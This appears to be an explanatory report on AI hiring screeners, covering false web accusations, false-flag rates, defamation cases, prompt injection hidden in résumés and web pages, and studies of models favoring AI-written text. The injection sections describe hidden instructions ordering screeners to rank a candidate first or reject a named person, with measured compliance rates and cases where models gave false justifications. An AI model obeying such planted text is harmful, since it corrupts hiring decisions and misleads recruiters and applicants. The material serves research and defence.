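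A false web page can mislead an AI model even if it is badly written. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by between 12 and 43 percentage points, and the style of the passage made little difference. Victims can't count on rebuttals to correct the error. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which one AI agent kept publishing false articles that other agents could search. The other agents accepted the fabricated claim about 84% of the time. When they could also publish articles that doubted or rejected it, acceptance fell only to about 80%. A detailed denial by the person concerned may carry more weight than these agents' rebuttals, as Shambaugh's seems to have done.

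None of these experiments involved a job application, and no published study seems to have tested how a hiring screener handles planted accusations. The closest is probably *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), which ran 210 résumés for 14 jobs through four models. It tested whether the models responded to real differences in qualifications and whether people without authority could change a result. The models read only the résumés and input from the system's users, with nothing from the web.

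The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. A tester could submit one résumé many times and change only the web material: nothing in the first batch, an anonymous accusation in the second, the same accusation on three sites in the third, and the accusation with a denial in the fourth. The test would need many runs because Talenteria's scores for identical résumés differed by more than a point.

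### How many flags would be false

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a job, and 20 of them have adverse material online that is true and about them. The tool flags 90% of these, or 18 people. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 people, because of namesakes, planted pages or bad summaries. The recruiter sees 47 flags, about 62% of which are false.

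The vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool is right about 97% of applicants, since it handles 969 of the 1,000 correctly. But applicants without adverse material outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so the tool's small error rate on the first group produces more flags than its high success rate on the second. If 100 of the 1,000 had adverse material, the same tool would produce 90 correct flags and 27 false ones, and only 23% of its flags would be false. If a vendor tested it on 500 people with adverse material and 500 without, 15 of its 465 flags would be false, or about 3%. That figure would be almost no help in predicting the share of false flags in a real applicant pool.

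An employer filling ten posts can drop all 47 flagged applicants and still have 953 to choose from, so it has little reason to find out which flags were wrong. The 29 wrongly flagged applicants lose their chance at the job, and the next employer's tool may well flag them again.

### What the defences cost

A corroboration rule would stop the tool from reporting an accusation unless a second, independent source supported it. The rule would have helped in Shah and Ozgur's worlds, where the lie usually stood alone, and Shah and Ozgur suggest that software could enforce such checks. But the tool would also miss true information that appears in only one source, such as a conviction that a single local paper reported. Suppose the rule cut the tool's catch rate from 90% to 60% and its error rate from 3% to 0.5%. The tool would then produce 12 correct flags and about 5 false ones. It would miss eight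 people with genuine adverse material instead of two, but for most jobs that looks worthwhile, because the share of flags that were false would drop from 62% to 29%.

The second source has to be independent, which is hard to establish when websites copy each other, and it has to be about the right person. A second source would not have protected MacIsaac, because several articles about the other man would have agreed with each other. The tool would need separate evidence linking the articles to the applicant, such as a matching age, employer or photograph. American consumer-reporting law already requires the companies it covers to take reasonable care over accuracy, and such a check would seem a natural part of that.

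A vendor can show the sources next to each claim at almost no cost. A recruiter who opened the articles about the Newfoundland man would probably have seen the mistake in a minute. But Germain says that people click links much less often when an AI has already given them an answer, and that a linked page sometimes doesn't contain the claim. The main burden is the time spent reading the sources, which at ten minutes a flag comes to nearly eight hours for 47 flags.

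Asking the applicant is the best way to catch mistaken identity, because she knows whether a page about an Anna Martin refers to her. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles the public work of experts, already checks whether a name fits several notable people and, if so, asks the user to choose or halts. A screener could ask the applicant instead, and 47 short emails take little time. The method works less well against planted accusations, since guilty applicants would deny them too, and an applicant can rarely prove that she never stole anything. Recruiters may also find it hard to forget an accusation after a convincing denial. The Sipekne'katik organisers confronted MacIsaac, and the concert still didn't go ahead.

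The bluntest defence is to exclude pages that nobody has verified, such as anonymous posts and complaints sites. This would block most planted content, including pages that contain commands to the model, and would have kept the accusation out of Anna Martin's file. It would not help MacIsaac if the articles came from ordinary newspapers. It would also hide some true and serious complaints, because people who are harassed at work often describe it first on social media or anonymously. Schuster and colleagues make the related point that models that favor institutions can give too little weight to people whose own accounts are more reliable. In the supplement experiment, no defence stopped the attack without making the reports worse. Still, a hiring screener can leave out much more than a research assistant can, and an employer that needs to know about criminal convictions can order a proper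 background check.

### Suing over an AI answer

An applicant harmed by a false summary might consider suing the company behind the software for defamation. AI companies have argued, with mixed success, that defamation law doesn't fit a chatbot's answers.

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as accused of embezzling from a non-profit organisation. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, in part because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed what ChatGPT said. More recent plaintiffs have got further. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have Robby Starbuck's case thrown out. In September, a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's claim proceed. These rulings mean only that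 the allegations, if true, could amount to defamation. Keene has since added that the false answers continued into late September 2026, long after he complained, which could help him show fault.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, a Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own words and not as a list of other people's pages. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, as So (2026) explains in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing American law can hold a developer liable if a defective design led to the defamatory statement.

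MacIsaac made a similar argument in Canada. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) describes the claim he filed in Ontario in February, which sought $1.5 million and blamed the AI Overview's "defective design". He had said earlier that he couldn't pay for a suit that might take years. Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that his side filed a notice ending the case on July 29. No court tested the claims. The notice gives no reason for ending the case, so he may have settled, run out of money or grown tired of it.

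All these plaintiffs knew what the software had written about them. So did Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview describing a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company says former customers told it they had cancelled because of what they read on Google. Recruiters rarely give applicants that kind of explanation. An applicant who suspects a false summary can type her name into the same chatbot, but the answer may differ from the one the recruiter read. A court could order the employer to hand over its records, but only after she sues, and she needs those records to know whether she has grounds to sue. In many states she has only one or two years to do so, usually counted from publication, even if she doesn't know about the false statement.

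Even if she got the summary, she would have to show that she lost the job because of it and not because of competition from the 300 other applicants. The employer could argue that the law partly protects good-faith communications about a candidate among people who need to know, and the chatbot's maker could point to its warnings about errors. She could instead sue the person who planted the page, if she could find them. A lawyer working for a share of the damages would probably decline the case, because damages based on a payroll accountant's salary would be too small.

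## Hidden instructions to AI screeners in résumés and web pages

A false web page harms an applicant only if the model treats its claims as true. A page or résumé can also contain instructions meant to dictate the model's conclusion directly, which is called prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's material as one run of text. A recruiter can tell a manager's memo from a cover letter by who handed it over, but the model has only the words and any labels the software adds, so it may follow a sentence in the résumé that reads like an order.

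According to *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), an injection can work only if some of the applicant's text ends up where the model reads instructions. The simplest screeners always meet this condition because they paste the résumé directly after the employer's instructions. Hiring is unusually exposed because applicants write the document they are assessed on and gain from a good result. Since a recruiter may also open the file, applicants who insert instructions usually hide them from people while keeping them readable to software.

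### How many résumés contain hidden text

The best measurement comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 résumés for hidden instructions. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, which had first removed names and contact details. A product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of them, dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications, and went back to July 2019.

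The researchers built two detectors. The cheaper one applies rules to find text that a reader probably couldn't see, then uses a language model to judge whether somebody put it there to influence screening or it is a formatting accident. The other uses a model to compare an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. Of the 62,029 résumés that both could process, both detectors flagged 517 as containing deliberate hidden text, and only one flagged another 361. The researchers then checked samples by hand. All 100 that they examined from those flagged by both were real cases, compared with 60 of 100 that only the cheaper detector had flagged and 41 of the 85 that only the other had. They found none among 100 résumés that neither had flagged.

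The cheaper detector, which costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé, then went through the whole collection and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. This is a reasonable estimate, but it could be wrong in either direction, so it isn't quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. Their hand checks imply about 724 real cases among the 62,029 résumés, fewer than the 793 that the cheaper detector flagged. But finding no cases in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with the detectors having missed cases in up to about 3% of unflagged résumés, which would be far more than they found.

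More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid skills, work experience or phrases from the job advertisement, presumably to satisfy keyword matching, and contained no instruction. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a form of prompt injection. Their proportions imply that only about 140 résumés in the whole collection, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Hiding keywords also predates ChatGPT. In the tracking-system data, the share of résumés with hidden text was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023.

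That share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and Barach repeats this, but the paper's own figures show the later decline. The estimated number of such résumés in the matching product still kept growing, because applications grew faster than the share fell.

Other published figures are much higher. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse in which 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections. But Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports that Greenhouse itself estimates that 1% of résumés contain hidden text. Both figures could be true if many people tried it in a few of their applications, but the gap is so wide that some respondents probably misunderstood the question.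 The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. That count may include formatting accidents, but they probably don't explain the whole difference, because the rules flagged only about 2% of résumés in hireEZ's data even before the model removed the accidents.

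Nobody knows what effect this hidden text had. The hireEZ résumés came without records of hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live systems because they might have harmed real applicants. Recruiters told Built In that the tactic doesn't sway hiring software, but they mostly learn of the attempts that somebody caught, and an applicant whose attempt succeeded would look to them like a strong candidate.

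### How often the instructions work

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much one added sentence can raise a résumé's ranking. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job over 100 rounds. The added sentence was either praise for the candidate or an order to rank the candidate above everyone else. When all ten candidates had five years of experience, the order raised the résumé by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini, and the résumé rose in 85% and 60% of cases, respectively. Praise worked equally well on DeepSeek but raised the résumé in only 7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

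DeepSeek's result is close to the maximum. A résumé that starts at a random place among ten can rise by only 4.5 places on average, and one in ten is already first. In other pools, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. In those pools, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by an average of 6.5 places. If the five less experienced candidates normally fill the bottom half, they could rise by at most seven places on average, so the one-sentence instruction usually put them at or near the top.

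The advantage shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and with DeepSeek it had almost vanished once about eight in ten résumés contained it. This offers little protection at present, because if 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a pool of 300 applications has about three of them, and most of those only hide keywords. An applicant who hides an instruction is probably the only one in the pool to do so, and the instruction worked best in that situation. The experiment favored the tactic in one way, because the résumés differed in little except experience and a single sentence could easily break a tie. Both models tested are also well behind current ones.

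In their November audit, Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B). Each model read synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and decided whether to shortlist the candidate. The researchers put an instruction at the top, middle or end of the résumé and counted how often the model's decision matched the instruction. Without protection, compliance reached about 96%. Separating the résumé from the employer's instructions reduced it to below 6%.

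Results varied widely between models. With only a warning that the résumé was evidence and nothing more, GPT-OSS-120B never complied with instructions in the résumé. MiniMax and DeepSeek complied much less often once the software also marked the résumé's text throughout. Nemotron kept complying despite both measures. The audit also used 56 résumés to test requests from an employer's staff who had no authority to change a decision. Similar measures cut compliance with those requests from about 65% to 1%.

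In all 93 cases where either kind of attack reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons were also wrong. In one case, the model recorded requirements as met after previously recording them as unmet. The recommendation could therefore look well supported to a recruiter who reads the explanation but not the résumé.

Barach's September benchmark has the most dramatic results, but it did not test a language model. Its screener is a small program that obeys any instruction outside a marked block and ignores any inside it. The benchmark contains 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with an injection, and counts an attack as successful if the screener obeys the injection, raises the score by more than ten points out of 100 or gives a better verdict. All 72 attacks succeeded against an undefended screener and none succeeded against a defended one. Barach acknowledges that both results follow from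 the program's design.

The success rates differ partly because the studies define success differently. Baxi and colleagues count a rise of a single place, whereas Roy and colleagues require a particular verdict. An instruction also has more influence over a ranking of near-identical candidates than over a check for a missing qualification, where the résumé itself contradicts the instruction. The studies also used different models and varied the wording and position of the instructions. None of the three tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, so none gives a current success rate for products built on those models.

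### When someone else plants the instruction

All the résumé experiments tested instructions in the applicant's favor. The Independent reports that some applicants also hide such instructions on their personal websites. But somebody with a grudge against Anna Martin could add an instruction to a page about her, telling any screener to reject her. She might never see it, and it could reach every employer whose software found the page.

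Blame is also harder to assign when the hidden instruction is on a web page. An employer that finds one in a résumé can reasonably suspect the person who sent it. It can't reasonably suspect the applicant over one on a web page, even if the instruction favors her, because an enemy might have planted a clumsy one to make her look like a cheat.

Web pages already contain instructions to AI systems, mostly for purposes unrelated to hiring. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrasings and adding results from two other search services. Site owners wrote many of them to disrupt or deter automated visitors. Only 48, on 40 pages, promoted a job candidate to a hiring screener. None of the study's categories covers attacks on a named person, though a search for known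 phrasings would miss attacks worded in unusual ways.

Site operators placed about four-fifths of the injections in the main collection. Contributors, such as people posting job listings, placed most of the rest. But 220 came from ordinary users in places like comment sections, so an attacker doesn't need to own a website. Google scanned a similar archive and found mostly unsophisticated attempts, many of them pranks or self-promotion. It also found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, where many screeners look first.

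Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 of the injections, which is close to what a screener does when it compiles a dossier. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and the smallest models did so in 8%. When they received the page's original code, the rate was 1.1%. The code can reveal that text is hidden from readers, a useful clue that a screener loses if it strips pages down to plain text. This clue probably helped some models recognise the injections, but other models failed because the input was too long.

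These rates are far below those for résumés, but they don't show that web pages are safer. The experimenters wrote the résumé instructions to change a hiring decision, whereas most of the web instructions had nothing to do with hiring, and many were requests for gibberish. A model may be more likely to follow an instruction that fits its task.

The same basic weakness applies to web pages, because a retrieved page reaches the model as text, just as a résumé does. Separating the page's text from the employer's instructions should help, though probably as unevenly as in Roy and colleagues' audit. But no published study seems to have tested a hostile instruction on a page that a hiring screener finds. The page would have to appear in the search results and pass identity matching before it could affect a score. It is also unclear whether models follow instructions to reject someone as readily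 as instructions to promote them. The crowding that Baxi and colleagues observed probably wouldn't protect the target, because it occurs when several applicants each tell the model to rank them first, and an instruction to reject Anna Martin would have no competing instruction to cancel it out.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the attack

Filters that look for suspicious wording are a weak defence on their own. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. Two detectors caught only seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags was correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés. In Barach's simulation, rewording got 16.7% of attacks past a full set of filters.

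Checking for hidden text works better than searching for particular words, since hidden text is odd in a résumé whatever its wording. Barach argues that this leaves the applicant with a dilemma, because software can detect hidden instructions and a recruiter can see visible ones. Somebody who posts instructions anonymously on a complaints site runs much less risk, because the text doesn't incriminate its author and the recruiter may never open the page.

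Structural defences limit what a document can do even if nobody recognises the attack. The simplest is to separate untrusted text from instructions. The software puts the employer's instructions in one part of the input and the applicant's material in a marked block, and tells the model to treat the block only as evidence. It also deletes any copy of the marker from the material, which could otherwise end the block early. This adds almost no overhead, but the model still reads the material and has to follow the instruction to treat it only as evidence, which Nemotron often failed to do.

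Extracting fixed fields from résumés gives a firmer guarantee against hidden instructions. In the version Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the step that ranks candidates receives only fields such as years of experience, not the résumé itself, so an instruction can't reach it through a field that accepts only a number. The instruction can still cause the model that reads the résumé to enter 15 years instead of five. If the recruiter wants a written summary, another model can draft one with blanks, using only the recruiter's question and the job advertisement, and software can fill in the blanks from the extracted fields. This approach is less flexible because somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter.

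Assessing each document separately keeps an instruction in one résumé away from the others. It also avoids an unrelated flaw that Roy and colleagues found when models compared two résumés. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. For web material, the nearest design in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper is a shopping assistant that summarises product reviews. A model reads each review alone and sorts its content into fixed categories, such as "easy to use", and a later step combines the results. A malicious review can then affect only the product it is about, and no single review should count for too much.

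Reading each document separately protects applicants less from malicious web pages than from malicious résumés. A malicious résumé can then help only its own author, but a malicious web page can still lower the rating of the person it describes, whom its author wanted to harm. Separate reading does at least stop the page from changing how the model interprets everything else about her.

None of these defences stops a plain false statement. Suppose a screener with all of them reads the complaint that Anna Martin stole from a client. The page contains no instruction, so the model is right to treat it as evidence. It accurately fills in the fields with an allegation of theft, an anonymous source, and a matching name and city. It reads her LinkedIn profile separately, which neither confirms nor contradicts the allegation, and the accusation stays in her file even though every safeguard has worked.

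The same is true of an applicant who openly claims ten years of experience but has two. Barach treats this as a verification problem, which separation can't solve because the screener is supposed to assess that claim. Checks that depend on evidence from outside the document might help. A call to a former employer might expose the lie, and a rule requiring corroboration might keep the theft accusation out of the dossier.

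## The experiment on screeners that prefer AI-written résumés

An applicant may gain an advantage by letting a chatbot write part of the résumé, without lying or hiding an instruction in it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether language models that screen résumés favor text they generated themselves. Their study is the main evidence for self-preference in hiring, but it was still a working paper in June 2026, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026).

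The researchers started with 2,484 anonymised résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers had written them before chatbots became common. The researchers kept the 2,245 with a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They deleted this paragraph, gave the rest of the résumé to a language model and asked it for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The word limit kept screeners from preferring the model's summaries just because they were longer.

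The same model then acted as the screener. It received the applicant's summary and the one it had written, in random order, and had to answer only "A" or "B". It did not receive the rest of the résumé or a job description, so the experiment compares paragraphs of roughly 50 words, not whole résumés.

The experiment tested nine models. Six were fairly capable for their time (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, LLaMA 3.3-70B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3), and three were small (Mistral-7B and two sizes of LLaMA 3.2). All are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

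### What the percentages measure

Xu and colleagues define self-preference as the difference between two probabilities:

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0)

Here Y′ = 1 means the model picked a summary, S = 1 means the model wrote it, and S = 0 means someone else did. The score is how often the model picks its own text minus how often it picks the alternative. A model with no preference scores zero. The model has to pick one of the two summaries, so a model that picks its own text 75% of the time picks the alternative 25% of the time and scores 50%. The six more capable models scored between 93% and 98%.

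A high score could simply mean that the model writes better summaries. The researchers therefore define a stricter measure that looks only at summaries a human would judge to be the better of the pair, marked Y = 1:

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Nobody can observe quality directly, so the researchers adjust for it mainly with a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. The controls include length, long words, grammar, emotional tone, apparent confidence, and how closely a summary matches the rest of the résumé in meaning and wording. The regression coefficient β measures the advantage that remains when the model wrote the text, and the adjusted score is (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1). For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the model is about ten times as likely to choose its own text as a human text with the same measured features.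 These odds correspond to 91% and 9%, a difference of 82 points.

After this adjustment, the six more capable models scored between 67% (GPT-4-turbo) and 82% (GPT-4o). Among the small models, Mistral-7B scored 28%, the larger LLaMA 3.2 scored 12% and the smaller one scored about zero. The university's release calls the 67% to 82% figures "rates", which makes them sound like the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own text. That share was about 83% to 91% after the adjustment.

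Earlier versions of the study give other ranges. In a version dated August 2025, Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 88%. They used the same 2,245 pairs and the same GPT-4o choices, but their regression had more controls, including punctuation and extra automatic measures of text similarity. Their two-page conference abstract from October 2025 gives 68% to 92% without a breakdown by model. The 92% is probably left over from an earlier estimate, because the text of the August version also gives 92% for GPT-4o, while its table gives 88%.

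The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. The top figure varies by ten points within the same experiment, which suggests that the adjusted numbers are imprecise. GPT-4o rejected its own summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, so the regression has few cases for estimating what would make the model choose differently. The AI summaries also differ quite consistently in style from the human ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of authorship from that of style.

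### From paired comparisons to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs in each. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screener. The screener had to choose four of the ten entries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each played the screener, and the published figures are averages across the three models.

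Xu and colleagues report that applicants who used the screener's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. Taken literally, this would raise a 20% chance of being shortlisted to between 24.6% and 32%. The gaps were smallest in automotive work and agriculture and largest in sales and accounting.

That calculation doesn't match the paper's chart, which plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so the figures are gaps in percentage points. The baseline in the simulation was 40%, since four of every ten entries got a place. The chart's label could refer to each group's share of the four places or to each group's chance of selection, and both readings imply a bigger advantage than the literal one.

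| Reading of "23% to 60%" | Chance with human-written summary | Chance with AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase on a 20% baseline | 20% | 24.6% to 32% |
| Gap in shares of the four places | 31% down to 16% | 49% up to 64% |
| Gap in chances of selection | 28.5% down to 10% | 51.5% up to 70% |

On either reading of the chart, applicants with an AI-written summary were at least 1.6 times as likely to be selected in the least affected occupation and at least four times as likely in the most affected one. This sounds alarming for someone like Anna Martin, who wrote her own résumé and works in accounting, one of the most affected fields.

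But the simulation probably exaggerates the effect on her. Each candidate competed against a copy of themselves with identical qualifications, and the screener again saw only the summaries. In a real pool, applicants differ in experience and the screener can usually read about it. The advantage must also shrink as more applicants use the same trick, as with hidden instructions.

The simulation also can't show that the applicant needs to guess which model the employer uses. Every AI summary in the pool came from the screener's own model, so a summary by a different model might have done just as well.

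### Were the AI summaries simply better?

The AI-written summaries were often more informative. The model wrote its summary after reading the rest of the résumé, whereas many applicants had used the space to say what job they wanted. One applicant's summary asked for a customer service position and mentioned a friendly, outgoing attitude. GPT-4-turbo's version named a degree, two languages and top customer-satisfaction ratings. The second gives a screener that sees only these two paragraphs much more information, so choosing it is sensible. The control for similarity to the rest of the résumé may remove some of this difference, but probably not all.

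Xu and colleagues ran a check in which they told the models to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing any facts. The adjusted score fell from 82% to 49% for GPT-4o and from 78% to 47% for Qwen, but only from 67% to 63% for GPT-4-turbo. Across the six more capable models, it ranged from 47% to 69%, so a substantial preference remained. Extra information seems to explain a good part of the original result for some models, but a polished summary also keeps more of the applicant's wording, which could weaken any preference for style.

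People might prefer the polished versions too, so the researchers paid 18 people from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, to judge summaries without knowing who wrote them. Nine of them compared human text with AI text, with three people and 30 pairs for each of three models. The models chose their own summaries even when these raters preferred the human-written ones. The August 2025 version of the paper expressed this as a self-preference of 100%, meaning that a model always picked its own summary, whichever one people thought was better.

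This is the best evidence that the models weren't just recognising quality, but it is weak. The 100% covers only those of the 30 pairs in which raters preferred the human text, which may be only a handful. The raters could open the original résumé, while the models couldn't, so the two groups were answering slightly different questions. Professional recruiters who knew the job might have judged differently from both.

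*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. The harmful kind, in which a model chose its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the model was bad at. Having the model reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful bias. Xu and colleagues' screeners had to answer with a single letter, so a product that makes the model reason first might show less bias, although a résumé summary, unlike those tasks, has no correct answer to check against.

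Even when a screener prefers a résumé because it is better written, that preference could cause trouble for employers. Writing a good application used to take some effort and ability, so employers could learn something about applicants from how well they wrote. Now anyone can get the same polish from a chatbot. A study of the hiring site Freelancer.com, which Pagan and colleagues cite in the audit described below, found that widespread AI writing made applications less informative and led clients to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

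### Its own text, or any AI text?

Xu and colleagues' study offers much weaker evidence of self-preference in the strict sense, in which a model also favors its own text over other models' text. Before controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over LLaMA's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28. With controls, these leads fell to 16 and 12 points. GPT-4o had no clear preference between its own text and LLaMA's, and it favored DeepSeek's text over its own by 18 points. LLaMA was close to neutral in both its comparisons.

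The comparison with human raters is inconclusive. In the August 2025 version, LLaMA favored its own text over GPT-4o's by 12.9 points, with a very narrow margin of error. The current version gives almost the same estimate, but the margin now runs from −22 to 47 points, so LLaMA may have no self-preference, or it may strongly prefer either its own text or GPT-4o's.

In the polishing check, GPT-4o's polished summaries lost in all four pairings that included them, including the two that GPT-4o judged. A model that favored its own text probably wouldn't produce this result. It seems more likely that several models agreed on which text was best, perhaps because GPT-4o had changed the applicants' wording less than the other models had.

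Work outside hiring has produced similar results. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products and scientific papers. The models mostly chose the AI versions, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Laurito and colleagues compared these choices with those of human raters and warned of implicit discrimination against people in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data by comparing which model wrote each text with which model chose it. If each model favored itself, its score for its own text should be noticeably higher than its scores for other models' text. The reanalysis found that the models shared a preference for AI writing but detected no additional preference for their own.

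Some reports of self-preference may also be statistical artifacts. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluators' uncertainty. On a hard question, a model may pick its own wrong answer by chance, which a simple count records as favoritism. Half of the reported results lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for this. The criticism barely weakens Xu and colleagues' comparison with human text, because a model that guessed would pick its own summary half the time, and GPT-4o picked its own in 98.8% of pairs. It casts more doubt on the small differences between one model's text and another's.

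### Recognition, familiarity or style

Xu and colleagues suggest that models may implicitly recognize their own text. They cite earlier research in which the models that were best at identifying their own writing also favored it most. But they didn't measure recognition themselves, and the correlation could arise because a model's distinctive style both makes its text easy to identify and leads the model to favor it.

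A simpler explanation is that screeners prefer familiar text. A model's own writing consists of words to which it assigns a high probability, and according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), models that act as evaluators tend to treat likely text as good text. This would favor a model's own output and that of similarly trained models, without the evaluator needing to identify the author.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of style. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from one to ten, using the CV alone, the letter alone or both. The audit produced 414,000 evaluations. Its models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are newer than those Xu and colleagues used.

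When the screeners saw only the letter, they largely agreed on which models wrote best. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.45 points above the norm for the same candidate. When the screeners also had the CV, the largest average advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference was more noticeable in that setting but still small. It was 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the highest of the nine, and essentially zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, the CVs of strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on average. These results are a good reason to expect less self-preference from a screener that reads the whole application than from one that sees a 50-word paragraph.

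The screeners' scores depended most on how closely a letter matched the meaning of the job advertisement, and considerably less on readability, which came second. GPT-4o-mini's letters matched the advertisement most closely, so they scored highly when the screeners saw only letters. But as a screener, GPT-4o-mini gave this match less weight than any other model did, so its letters did well mostly because of how other models scored them. A preference for close matches might also explain why the recruitment platforms that Privacy International tested gave higher scores to CVs by ChatGPT.

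Pagan and colleagues then checked for anything that style couldn't explain. With the CV and letter together, measured features of the text accounted for 91.0% of the remaining explainable variation, and knowing which model wrote the letter accounted for 91.1%. A hidden signature that only the model itself can detect could therefore explain very little. A model could still recognise its own writing by the measured features, though. And because AI wrote every letter, the audit didn't directly test why models prefer AI text to human text.

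Small average differences can still push some applicants out of the top half. When everyone used the same model, random variation in the scores displaced about two of the 25 strongest candidates. About 1.8 more lost their places in the worst pairing, where the strongest candidates used letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used letters by DeepSeek V3.2. Applicants who rely on free local models may be poorer on average, but they aren't a group that discrimination law expressly protects.

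A preference across models for certain features of AI writing probably explains most of what Xu and colleagues found, with a smaller preference for the model's own text in some cases. An applicant could probably benefit from using any reasonably good model, even if the employer uses a different one.

### What the two remedies achieve

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference for AI text over human text. In one, they told the screener to look only at the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote the résumé. In the other, they had the original screener vote alongside the two small LLaMA 3.2 models, which had little or no self-preference.

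| Screener | Adjusted score before | With instruction | With vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

According to the university's release, these strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did so for all three models, but the instruction did so only for LLaMA. With the instruction, GPT-4o still picked its own text about four times in five. The estimate for the instruction is also sensitive to the controls, since GPT-4o fell from 88% to 48% in the August 2025 version. The instruction is free, so an employer might as well use it, but relying on it would be unwise.

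The vote looks much better, but some of the improvement would occur even if the two small models chose at random. They would both disagree with the main screener, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time, which would cut any preference in half. GPT-4o's 82% would fall to 41%. The measured result was 30%, so the small models probably did lean a little towards the human text.

Random votes would also overturn a quarter of the main screener's good decisions. The experiment couldn't detect this harm, because both summaries in a pair described the same person, so neither choice could reject a better candidate. An employer would do better to build a panel from capable models with different preferences, but the agreement that Pagan and colleagues observed suggests that such models may be hard to find.

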